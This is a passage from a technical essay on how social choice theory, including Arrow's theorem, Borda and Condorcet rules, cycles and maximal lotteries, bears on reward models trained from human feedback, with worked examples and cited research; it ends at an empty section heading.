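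Their main point is about the features a reward model uses. Before scoring an output, a typical reward model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and it can give two outputs different scores only if their embeddings differ. If the embedding in this example cannot distinguish y1 from y3, the two must get equal scores, which hides the cycle but also hides the two-thirds majority for y3 over y1. A richer embedding that distinguishes them brings the cycle back.

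Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the loss always splits into these two components. The first comes from differences that the embedding hides, and a richer embedding reduces it. But a richer embedding tends to raise the second, which comes from preferences that no single score can fit. In their tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for embeddings of medium size.

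The loss may be lower with a medium-sized embedding only because the reward model fails to distinguish some of the outputs people disagree about, so the lower loss does not necessarily mean that the embedding treats their disagreements better. Methods such as Nash learning avoid this problem by working with the pairwise preferences directly.

### Why sampling can change the winner

The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so a Bradley–Terry reward model does too. The reward model's scores therefore depend on which outputs the human raters happened to see.

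So far each output has counted once as an opponent. But a developer may draw some kinds of output more often than others. The Borda score is then the chance that a random reinforcer prefers an output to a randomly drawn opponent. We can apply this version to the colour example:

- Against a red or a blue opponent, blue's win rate is 10 points higher than red's, with a contest between two outputs of the same colour counting as a tie.
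- Against a green opponent, red's win rate is 40 points higher than blue's, because everyone prefers red to green but only 60% prefer blue to green.

Red therefore scores higher than blue if green makes up more than one fifth of the outputs drawn, and lower if green makes up less. How often the developer samples green determines which of the two gets the higher score, even though nobody ranks green first and nobody changes their mind about red and blue. Collecting more judgments in the same proportions doesn't change this.

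This problem is hard to avoid with language models because they often generate the same answer in many wordings. A developer can merge exact copies, but deciding when two paraphrases count as the same answer is harder. Procaccia and colleagues call such paraphrases approximate clones. They define a training method as robust if adding an output close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes the other scores. They prove that the standard fit is not robust.

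The researchers illustrate the failure with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. They trained one reward model on the original dataset and another on a version with added clones. The first model gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, while the second gave the highest to descriptions about art.

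#### Weighting by uniqueness

Their remedy treats every possible response as a point in a space and weights each output by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other output in the data, so outputs in crowded regions get small weights. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights.

In a simple example, the space is a square, and outputs at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third output reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy about 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, a little more than the original's 0.375. In the standard fit, the same addition would raise their combined share of the outputs from one third to one half.

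With these weights, adding clones to the Paris data left the average scores for food, art and romance roughly the same. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that the method is robust in general if people's preferences change gradually across the space.

The proof leaves the developer to decide which outputs count as similar, by choosing an embedding and a distance measure. Two answers with nearly the same words can differ in the one fact that matters. The method also doesn't restore IIA, because it ranks outputs by a weighted average of their wins, and adding a new output that isn't a copy can still change the order of the others.

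It is unclear how much damage clones do in practice. Procaccia and colleagues say that their case study doesn't show how common clones are, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly into topics. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of each pair of responses, whereas a freshly generated response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses before fitting, so that each group has more comparisons.

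### When the reward model overrules everyone

The Borda count always respects a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers y to y′, then anyone who ranks y′ above some third output also ranks y above it. So y gets at least as many votes as y′ against every other output, and it gets every vote against y′ itself, which gives it the higher Borda score. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore satisfies Pareto under the idealised conditions.

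But those conditions let each output have its own score, whereas a real reward model must also score outputs that nobody has judged, so it computes scores from features. Changing one output's score therefore changes others too. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They prove that fitting such a reward with Bradley–Terry, or with any similar convex loss, can reverse a unanimous preference.

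Their proof uses three outputs, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. A larger group of reinforcers broadly prefers a to b and b to c, and a smaller group has the opposite preferences. Everyone prefers the copy of c to c itself. But the features of those two outputs are almost identical, so getting this comparison wrong adds very little to the loss. The weights that best fit the large disagreements happen to put c above its copy. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong parameter value in the proof, which can be corrected without changing the result.)

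Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a smaller example with only one reinforcer. Filling in some numbers, suppose that three outputs have two features each:

| Output | Features | Value to the reinforcer | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The reinforcer gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, which ranks the outputs a, c, b. The fit can use any weights whose squares add up to 1. The best-fitting weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, which rank b above c even though the reinforcer, the only person consulted, prefers c.

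Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Output a is far from the other two, so both comparisons involving it strongly affect the loss, and a high weight on the first feature improves both. That leaves little weight for the second feature, which decides between b and c. With several reinforcers, no explicit limit is needed, because their disagreements have a similar effect by penalising large weights.

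#### Can a larger model avoid the problem?

The failure can still occur with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. These are worst-case results. They show that some dataset would cause the failure for each such reward model, but leave open how often real data does.

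Developers control which outputs people compare, and a better choice of comparisons can help. If the differences between the compared outputs have equal lengths and are spread evenly across all directions, then under some further assumptions a linear reward satisfies Pareto again. No real dataset will be this even, and the reward can still go against majorities.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the failure matters even though unanimity is rare among hundreds of reinforcers, because the voters can be principles instead of people. In some training methods, a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, guide the comparisons. One answer may well be better than another on all three, and a reward model that preferred the worse one would be hard to defend.

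Ge and colleagues show that fitting a linear reward to majority labels matches every majority preference whenever some linear reward can. But they also prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority, including this one, violates the Pareto condition for some profile of preferences.

Their own rule meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the outputs that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The rule assumes that each reinforcer's own ranking comes from a linear reward, an assumption that a developer could not easily check.

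### A test on real rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how often a linear reward contradicts what groups of people prefer. Their data come from a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing a political or social question. In each of 2,710 votes, five people ranked four statements on their group's question.

In each trial, the researchers drew 500 of these votes at random, giving 2,000 statements. An embedding model turned each question and statement into 768 numbers. The researchers listed every pair of statements on which the five people were unanimous or had a majority, and where the majorities formed a cycle, they removed enough of those pairs to break it. A single linear reward had to fit all the remaining pairs.

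Their method adds a small correction to each statement's linear score so that every listed preference can hold. It then searches for weights that keep the corrections small, and penalises each comparison that the linear score alone gets wrong. A correction is useless for a statement that nobody has ranked, so they discard the corrections after fitting and test only the linear scores. The table shows the share of preferences that each reward reversed.

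| Preferences reversed | Linear Bradley–Terry | Method of Nasipuri and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |

The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, so the voting rule that Bradley–Terry applies cannot explain the 2.24% that were reversed. The likely cause is the linear restriction, as in the proof by Ge and colleagues. The failure they predicted therefore does occur with real human rankings, though only in about one unanimous pair in 45.

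The majority preferences are harder to interpret. Some of the 22.71% may be cases where the Borda count would overrule a majority even if every statement had its own score. Someone who thinks Borda is the right rule would not regard those cases as errors. Others may come from the restriction, and the figures don't separate the two kinds.

The comparison also favours the new method in two ways. The new method is trained to avoid the same reversals that the test counts, while Bradley–Terry is trained on a different objective. And the test uses the preferences that the rewards were fitted to, so it doesn't show which reward would rank new statements better. But the new method found linear weights that gave far fewer reversals on these data with the same 768 features, so most of Bradley–Terry's reversals come from its loss and not from the limits of a linear reward.

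### How training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig point out that RLHF differs from an election, which usually has a short list of candidates and a fixed set of voters who can each rank the whole list. In RLHF, the possible outputs are endless, the evaluators are a sample who may not represent the public, and each compares only a few pairs. A reward model also has to score outputs nobody has seen, while an election has to name a winner. These differences affect what a developer can conclude from Arrow's theorem.

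#### Pairs instead of ballots

A developer who pools pairwise judgments can learn at most what share of people prefer each output to each other one. That is enough to apply Borda, Copeland, Minimax or Kemeny's rule, but not plurality or instant runoff, which count first choices. Suppose one reinforcer ranks the outputs s1, s2, s3 and another ranks them s3, s2, s1, so that every pair is tied. If their rankings were s2, s1, s3 and s3, s1, s2, every pair would still be tied, but the first choices would be s2 and s3 instead of s1 and s3.

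The format of the data already rules out some ways of treating people equally. Arrow's theorem covers every rule that remains, because a rule that uses only the pairwise shares still turns profiles into rankings.

#### Sampled people

Real comparisons can also form a cycle when the population's preferences don't. In the colour example, blue is a Condorcet winner, but one label per pair produced a cycle 24% of the time. More labels would remove that cycle, but not the one in the 30/45/25 profile, where the majorities conflict. Arrow's theorem is about conflicts of that kind. A developer who finds a cycle in sparse data can't immediately tell which kind it is.

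#### Unseen outputs

Arrow's conditions apply to a fixed list of options, so Dai and Fleisig restate some related conditions for a reward model. Their version of unanimity covers people and outputs outside the training data. If everyone would prefer one output to another by more than some margin, the reward model must score the preferred output higher by more than that margin.

Their version of the Condorcet condition is less convincing because it replaces the majority with an average. If three of five people prefer y to y′ by 1 point each and the other two prefer y′ by 3 points each, y′ has the higher average score although the majority prefers y. A reward model could therefore satisfy this condition and still rank a response above one that most people prefer.

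A reward model doesn't pick a winner, so Dai and Fleisig also doubt that the requirement to elect a majority's first choice has a clear meaning in RLHF. But the next stage of training shifts probability towards the outputs with the highest scores, and in the colour example it can leave red with more than 95% of the probability. For a prompt with a few distinct answers, the result is close to picking a winner.

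The need to generalise offers a way out of Arrow's theorem if everyone's preferences are linear in a single feature. The theorem requires a rule that handles every ranking, and some rankings can't occur when preferences depend on the same few features. With one feature, people can only want more of it or less of it, so at most two opposite rankings of the outputs are possible, and majorities can't form a cycle. With two or more features, three outputs may not lie on a line, and Hollender and Kraiczy note that such outputs can have any score differences under a linear reward. All six rankings of those outputs are then possible, and Arrow's theorem applies to them in full. The embedding in the Habermas Machine test had 768 features.

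## How often does the majority preference fail to exist?

Cycles can occur in real feedback, but they may be rare. How rare depends on whether we count profiles with any cycle, profiles without a Condorcet winner, or profiles in which common voting rules pick different winners.

A profile can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four outputs. Majorities of 51%, 51% and 54% form a cycle among y1, y2 and y3, but y4 beats each of those outputs with 51% to 53% of the vote. A reward model can't agree with all of these majorities, but it could still give y4 the highest score.

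Voting rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. In the earlier example with three colours, Borda picks red and Copeland picks blue, although the majorities form a consistent ranking.

If there are no ties, a profile without a Condorcet winner contains a cycle. We can start at any output, move to one that beats it, and keep going. The number of outputs is finite, so we eventually return to one we have already visited.

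### Random rankings

Suppose three people each rank three outputs at random. Each person has six possible rankings, so there are 216 equally likely combinations. In a cycle, s1 beats s2, s2 beats s3 and s3 beats s1. Each of these majorities needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so each person must supply exactly two votes. This happens only when one person holds each of the rankings s1, s2, s3; s2, s3, s1; and s3, s1, s2, which can occur in six ways. The opposite cycle can also occur in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%. It rises towards 8.8% as the number of people grows.

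With more outputs, cycles soon become hard to avoid. Liu and colleagues prove this by dividing the outputs into separate groups of three. When rankings are random, the order of the outputs in one group is independent of the order in the others, so each group is a fresh chance for a cycle. With three people, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18. If there are n outputs, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

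1 − (17/18)^(n/3)

This comes to about 44% for 30 outputs and more than 99% for 300. The true probabilities are higher, because outputs from different groups can also form cycles. Thirty outputs contain 4,060 sets of three, and the argument covers only ten of them.

Condorcet winners disappear much more slowly:

| Number of outputs, ranked at random by three people | Probability of a cycle | Probability of a Condorcet winner |
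| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| 30 | At least 44% | About 44% |
| 300 | At least 99.7% | About 15% |

For three people, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of outputs. With more people, it falls faster.

### What a cycle means for a reward model

Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures the majority preferences if it gives y a higher score than y′ whenever a majority prefers y to y′. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

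Scores cannot form a cycle, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose there is no cycle. Then there is a Condorcet winner, and we can give it the highest score. The remaining outputs also contain no cycle, so one of them beats all the rest and can have the next highest score. Repeating this gives every output a score.

Any cycle of more than three outputs contains a cycle of three. Suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4 and y4 beats y1. If y4 also beats y2, then y2, y3 and y4 form a cycle of three. If y2 beats y4, then y1, y2 and y4 do. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, so it is enough to look for cycles among three outputs.

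The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, not only to the Bradley–Terry formula. It establishes when suitable scores exist, but not whether training finds them. The colour example has no cycle, so some scores match all three majorities, yet the usual fit still puts red above blue, contrary to the majority preference.

### How much depends on the random rankings?

Random rankings are unrealistic, because they make a garbled answer as likely to come first as a fluent one. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which each output has a weight. Each person ranks the outputs from the top down, and an output's chance of taking the next place is its weight divided by the total weight of the outputs not yet placed. If the weights stay between fixed limits and the number of people doesn't change, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows.

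This result mostly concerns small panels. Under these assumptions, the chance that a person prefers y to y′ is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. A reward model can therefore fit the whole population's preferences perfectly, and a cycle can arise only because a small panel is an imperfect sample of that population.

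For example, suppose three outputs have weights of 4, 2 and 1. With three people, the majority preference forms a cycle about 2.5% of the time. With 101 people, it does so less than one time in 1,000.

The bound that Liu and colleagues prove for weighted outputs also becomes very weak as the panel grows. In the most favourable case, where all the weights are equal, the bound for five people doesn't reach 50% until there are about 16,000 outputs. For 100 people, the number of outputs needed to reach 50% has 79 digits.

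The theorem shows that a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of outputs grows. Dong and colleagues incorrectly cite it as showing that this happens as the number of annotators grows. If the outputs have different weights, adding annotators eventually makes a cycle less likely.

Neither version describes a population divided into blocs, like the one in Mishra's example, where the cycle comes from the division itself rather than from chance in sampling. How often populations divide this way is an empirical question.

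### Cycles in elections

The most extensive evidence comes from elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings and tallied the result of every pairwise contest.

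They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, and even that case is doubtful. When they redrew the sample of respondents 10,000 times, 74% of the new samples had no cycle. When they weighted the respondents to correct for groups that the survey had under-represented, the cycle disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 97% of the samples.

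Cycles below a Condorcet winner were almost as rare. Of the about 8,000 sets of three parties or candidates across all the elections, only five (0.06%) formed a cycle. We would expect 8.8% to do so if large numbers of people voted at random.

Earlier evidence was much thinner. Barbaro and Kurella note that the last review, in 2014, did not settle how much cycles matter in practice, mainly because reliable data were lacking. They found only two national elections in the earlier literature that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and in the United States in 2016. They also cite a 2025 study of 196 parliamentary elections by Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis. In every election, there was at least one party that no other party beat, but in most of them no party strictly beat every other. The difference seems to be about ties or near-ties, not cycles.

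Researchers have also reported cycles in legislatures. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) lists cases from the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. It also includes Riker's claim that amendments to a farm spending bill formed a cycle in the US House of Representatives in 1953. Mackie disputes nearly all such historical cases.

These results don't transfer directly to language models, because an election has a short list of parties and a model can produce any number of outputs. If sets of three outputs formed cycles as rarely as sets of three parties do, a list of 30 outputs would still contain two or three cycles on average. A reward model would have to rank a few pairs of outputs contrary to the majority preference, but there would probably still be a Condorcet winner.

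#### Do the rules pick different winners?

Common voting rules disagree more often than majority preferences form cycles. In the survey data, 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners, so the two rules disagreed in about one election in 15. This is fairly reassuring for RLHF, which follows the Borda order in idealised conditions, but only if people's preferences about outputs resemble their preferences about political parties.

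Plurality often fails to put the Condorcet winner first. When Barbaro and Kurella compared their Condorcet winners with the actual election results, they found that the Condorcet winner came first in 79% of presidential elections, but in only 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation. Vicente Fox won the Mexican presidency in 2000 although, according to the survey, he would have lost to each of his rivals head to head.

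Instant runoff seems much closer to the Condorcet methods. In 2024–25, researchers at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy studied about 4,000 real elections with ranked ballots and found that the two almost always chose the same winner.

### Why voters' preferences rarely form cycles

Many voters judge parties partly by how far left or right they are, so their rankings aren't random. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that judging options on a single scale like this can rule out cycles.

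Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less as they get further from it in either direction. People can have different favourites, but they must all use the same line. By Black's theorem, which Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) state in *Beyond Arrow*, pairwise majority always produces a transitive ranking if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd.

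For example, suppose nine reinforcers compare a short, a medium and a long answer, and differ only in how much detail they like.

| Reinforcers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Short | Medium | Long |
| 1 | Medium | Short | Long |
| 1 | Medium | Long | Short |
| 3 | Long | Medium | Short |

The medium answer beats the short one by 5 to 4 and the long one by 6 to 3. The short answer beats the long one by 5 to 4, so there is no cycle.

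To see why this always works, we can line up the nine reinforcers by the length of their favourite answer. The fifth is in the middle, and their favourite is the medium answer. The fifth person and the four before them prefer the medium answer to any longer one, because the longer answer is further from their favourite in the same direction. The fifth person and the four after them likewise prefer it to any shorter one, so the medium answer has a majority in every contest. If we remove the winner, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so we can find second place in the same way, and then third.

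This is a way out of Arrow's theorem, because pairwise majority then meets every condition except unrestricted domain.

The rules can still disagree when preferences are single-peaked. In this example, plurality picks the short answer, which has four first choices. Instant runoff removes the medium answer, which has only two first choices, and then picks the short one by 5 to 4. Borda picks the medium answer, as Condorcet methods do. A developer can therefore face a choice between rules even when the majority preference is clear.

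The preferences in Mishra's example are not single-peaked. If they were, the three outputs could be placed on a line so that nobody ranked the middle one last, because one of the other two would always be further from their favourite. But each output is some bloc's last choice, so none can go in the middle.

#### When preferences are only roughly single-peaked

Large groups of real voters always include some who don't fit the pattern. Barbaro and Kurella argue that a rough fit is usually enough, as long as few people rank the middle option last.

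They illustrate this with the Dutch election of 2017. The party D66 lay between GroenLinks on its left and the VVD on its right. Among 938 respondents, the VVD led GroenLinks by only 376 to 368, and D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327. Reversing both results would create a cycle in which GroenLinks beats the VVD, the VVD beats D66, and D66 beats GroenLinks.

D66's position as Condorcet winner was more secure than these small margins suggest. A slightly different sample would produce a cycle only if it reversed both results, and the only strict ranking that helps to reverse both puts GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66, the middle party, last. Only about 5% of respondents held that ranking. Other respondents who help to reverse one result either count against reversing the other or don't affect it.

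### Answers that differ in several ways

People judge an answer by more than its length. Suppose three answers have the following scores for accuracy, brevity and warmth, where 3 is best, and each of three reinforcers cares about only one of these qualities.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| s2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| s3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Answer s1 beats s2 on accuracy and warmth, s2 beats s3 on accuracy and brevity, and s3 beats s1 on brevity and warmth. Each majority is 2 to 1, and together they form a cycle. Each reinforcer applies a sensible standard consistently, but they don't share a single scale.

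Barbaro and Kurella summarise two older results. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when options differ along several dimensions, the existence of a Condorcet winner depends on people's ideal positions balancing each other around one point, which is very unlikely in a large group. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without this balance, a cycle can extend across the whole set of options.

These results apply when the options can lie anywhere in a continuous space. With only a few options, a Condorcet winner may exist even without the symmetry. This seems to happen in elections. Barbaro and Kurella analysed the ratings and needed three dimensions to describe voters' preferences in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%, yet cycles were almost absent.

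Majority preferences can cycle when people judge answers on several qualities, but that doesn't make cycles common. For language models, their frequency depends largely on how similarly people weigh those qualities. If nearly everyone puts accuracy first, majorities will mostly prefer the more accurate answer. Cycles are more likely when the answers are about equally accurate and people disagree about which quality matters next.

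### Evidence from AI data

The most relevant data would be rankings of several outputs for the same prompt by the same people. The Habermas Machine study collected such rankings from small groups, with four statements each, but nobody appears to have published a count of the cycles. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), the system chose the top statement by the Schulze method. This Condorcet method can name a winner even when there is a cycle, so the procedure wouldn't have revealed any.

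As a baseline, if five people rank four statements at random, there is no Condorcet winner about 14% of the time. That would be roughly 380 of the 2,710 votes that Nasipuri and colleagues used. The actual number is probably lower, because the system wrote the statements to capture common ground, but it could be higher if the groups were sharply divided.

#### People comparing AI models

There is more evidence about whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines seven sets of human comparisons, five of them from Chatbot Arena. The tasks included writing text, answering questions about images, and generating images and video.

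All seven sets had a Condorcet winner, but in four of them the majority preferences among the other models were not transitive. In a set of eight image generators, the winner beat each of the others with 60% to 74% of the vote. Among the others, model B beat D with 52%, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%.

A cycle with such small majorities could easily be due to chance. It takes about 10,000 comparisons to distinguish a 51% share from an even split with reasonable confidence. For three of the seven sets, Gharat and colleagues required only that each pair of models be compared at least once.

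These data are also weak evidence of how often people's preferences over outputs form cycles. A model's win rate is an average over many prompts, and different users judge different pairs. The averages could form a cycle even if no single prompt did, because one model might beat a second on coding answers and lose to a third on poems. The averages could also hide cycles on particular prompts.

#### Metrics as voters

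Gordienko and colleagues found cycles much more often, in 51 of the 57 subjects covered by MMLU, a test of language models. But the voters in their study are metrics rather than people. Each metric ranks the models, and one model beats another if more metrics favour it.

In formal logic, for example, ranking three models by accuracy, speed and answer length, with shorter answers ranked higher, produced the pattern of Condorcet's paradox. From best to worst, the order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by length.

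The figure of 51 counts every subject in which a search through different combinations of metrics found at least one cycle. It is not the chance of a cycle in a typical comparison. When the researchers tested a wide range of combinations of models and metrics, pairwise majority was transitive in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. (The random figure is low partly because many combinations had more than three models or an even number of metrics, which can tie.)

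The choice of metrics made a large difference. With three measures of accuracy, pairwise majority was always transitive. With two measures of accuracy and one of efficiency, it was transitive 99.94% of the time, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, this fell to 80.84%. This fits the earlier example with accuracy, brevity and warmth, since cycles became common only when the voters were measuring different things. These figures don't measure how often human reinforcers disagree in this way.

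### Why one label per comparison hides cycles

We can't use ordinary training data to measure how often the majority preference fails to exist, either. Many datasets contain only one judgment of each pair of outputs, and often only one pair for each prompt. If nobody has compared s3 with s1 or s2, the data cannot show a cycle among the three.

Even if people judge all three pairs, single labels are a poor guide to whether the majority preference has a cycle. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen reinforcer about each pair. The three labels form a cycle only 32% of the time in Mishra's example, where the majority preference has a cycle, compared with 24% in the colour example, where it has none.

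More labels for each pair would help, but a developer would need about 400 labels comparing s1 with s2 to be reasonably sure that the 55% majority for s1 is real.

A developer also can't tell from pairwise labels why a cycle exists. Suppose two thirds of the labels favour s1 over s2, two thirds favour s2 over s3, and two thirds favour s3 over s1. These figures could come from three equal blocs, each with a consistent ranking. They could also come from people who are all alike and choose inconsistently, each picking the more popular output of any pair two thirds of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three outputs are needed. If each reinforcer ranked all three outputs, the developer could see how many people held each ranking, and whether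 the cycle came from blocs that disagree.

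## Can a random choice among outputs settle the matter?

When majorities form a cycle, more than half of the reinforcers will prefer some other output to whichever one the developer picks. The developer can instead give each output a probability. This suits language models, which already choose words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. A trained model is in effect a lottery over outputs, so the developer needs a rule for setting the probabilities.

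### The maximal lottery

The majority margin of one output over another is the number of reinforcers who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. In Mishra's 30/45/25 example, s1 has a margin of 10 over s2 (55 − 45), s2 has a margin of 50 over s3, and s3 has a margin of 40 over s1.

To compare two lotteries, we draw one output from each, note the margin between them, and average over all possible draws. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and credit Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically.

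The maximal lottery is also an optimal strategy in a game. Two players each choose an output in secret, and the player whose output loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. Someone who always chose s1 would lose 40 a round to an opponent who noticed and chose s3, and the other two outputs are just as easy to exploit. But because the game is zero-sum, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some way of randomising never loses on average, whatever the opponent does.

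For Mishra's example, let p1, p2 and p3 be the probabilities of the three outputs. The lottery must not lose to any single output, which gives three conditions:

- Against s1: 40 × p3 must be at least 10 × p2.
- Against s2: 10 × p1 must be at least 50 × p3.
- Against s3: 50 × p2 must be at least 40 × p1.

The third condition requires p2 to be at least 0.8 × p1. The second requires 0.8 × p1 to be at least 4 × p3, and the first requires 4 × p3 to be at least p2. The chain starts and ends with p2, so all three quantities are equal. The only solution is 50% for s1, 40% for s2 and 10% for s3.

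As a check, the table shows how many of the 100 reinforcers prefer the lottery's output to each opponent. Two copies of the same output count as a tie.

| Opponent | If the lottery gives s1 (50%) | If it gives s2 (40%) | If it gives s3 (10%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always s1 | 50 | 45 | 70 | 50 |
| Always s2 | 55 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Always s3 | 30 | 75 | 50 | 50 |

Any other lottery is a mixture of these three opponents, so it also does no better than a draw.

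More obvious lotteries fail this test. If each output has a probability of one third, always giving s2 beats the lottery by about 57 to 43. Random dictatorship picks a reinforcer at random and follows that person's first choice. It gives probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, and loses to s2 by about 55 to 45. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model resembles a random dictatorship before any fine-tuning, because it imitates text by many people, with more weight on those who wrote more.

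The maximal lottery gives the highest probability to s1, which the Borda count ranks last. In a cycle of three, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the largest margin is s2's win over s3. Because of that margin, an opponent trying to beat the lottery would often choose s2, and s1 is the only output that beats s2.

This is a strange reason to show people s1. On average, the lottery gives 35.5 of the 100 reinforcers their first choice and 35.5 their last. Always choosing s2 would give 45 their first choice and 25 their last. A supporter of Borda could reasonably prefer that, even though 55 people would rather have s1 than s2.

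### Arrow's conditions with lotteries

Arrow suggested in 1951 that a theory of choice between probabilities might resolve his paradox. Brandl and Brandt worked out when it does in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017; published in *Econometrica* in 2020). In their version, a voting rule takes each person's preferences between lotteries and returns the group's. Pareto and IIA also apply to lotteries.

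They replace the requirement that the group's preferences be transitive with two others, continuity and convexity. Continuity means that a tiny change in the odds never reverses a strict preference. Convexity means, for example, that a mixture of two lotteries that are both better than a third is also better than the third. Together, these conditions ensure that the group always has a best lottery, meaning one to which it prefers no other.

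The result depends on how individuals compare lotteries. Suppose someone ranks three outputs s1, s2, s3 from best to worst, and can have either s2 for certain or a lottery with a 60% chance of s1 and a 40% chance of s3. Under what Brandl and Brandt call pairwise comparison, this person prefers whichever option is more likely to give the better output. The lottery gives a better output than s2 60% of the time, so they choose it, even if s1 is only slightly better than s2 and s3 is dangerous medical advice.

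Brandl and Brandt prove two things about rules that treat people equally, satisfy Pareto and IIA, and allow any ranking of the outputs:

- With at least four outputs, such a rule is possible only if everyone compares lotteries by pairwise comparison.
- With at least five outputs, there is exactly one such rule. It prefers the lottery with the higher expected majority margin, so its top choice is the maximal lottery.

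This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the group's preferences among single outputs still follow the majority and can form a cycle. The rule can select a best lottery without ranking the outputs.

#### How plausible is the assumption about individuals?

Most economic theory assumes that people maximise expected utility. If s1, s2 and s3 are worth 10, 9 and 0 to someone, the lottery above is worth 6 on average, so they should choose s2 over the lottery. Brandl and Brandt show that if both individuals and the group maximise expected utility, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment are compatible only when each person sorts the outputs into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The rule is then approval voting, which counts how many people accept each output.

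Pairwise comparison can also make one person's preferences cyclic. Suppose someone ranks four outputs a, b, c, d from best to worst and compares three options: c for certain; a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of d; and a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of d. The first option beats the second 60% of the time. The second beats the third by 40% to 36%, with ties the rest of the time, and the third beats the first 60% of the time. Brandl and Brandt cite a 2018 study by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna that found significant experimental evidence of such preferences. But people who sometimes choose this way may still want a developer to consider how bad the worst output is.

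#### What IIA protects

IIA in this theorem applies to comparisons between lotteries, not to the probabilities in the final choice. In Mishra's example, the group prefers s1 to s2 whatever people think of s3. But if the 45 reinforcers who rank s3 second move it to last place, s1 beats both other outputs and its probability rises from 50% to 100%. The probability of s2 falls from 40% to zero, although nobody has changed how they rank s1 against s2.

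Removing an output that has no chance of winning a maximal lottery leaves the lottery unchanged, but a third output that takes part in a cycle can change it.

#### Is there a unique rule after all?

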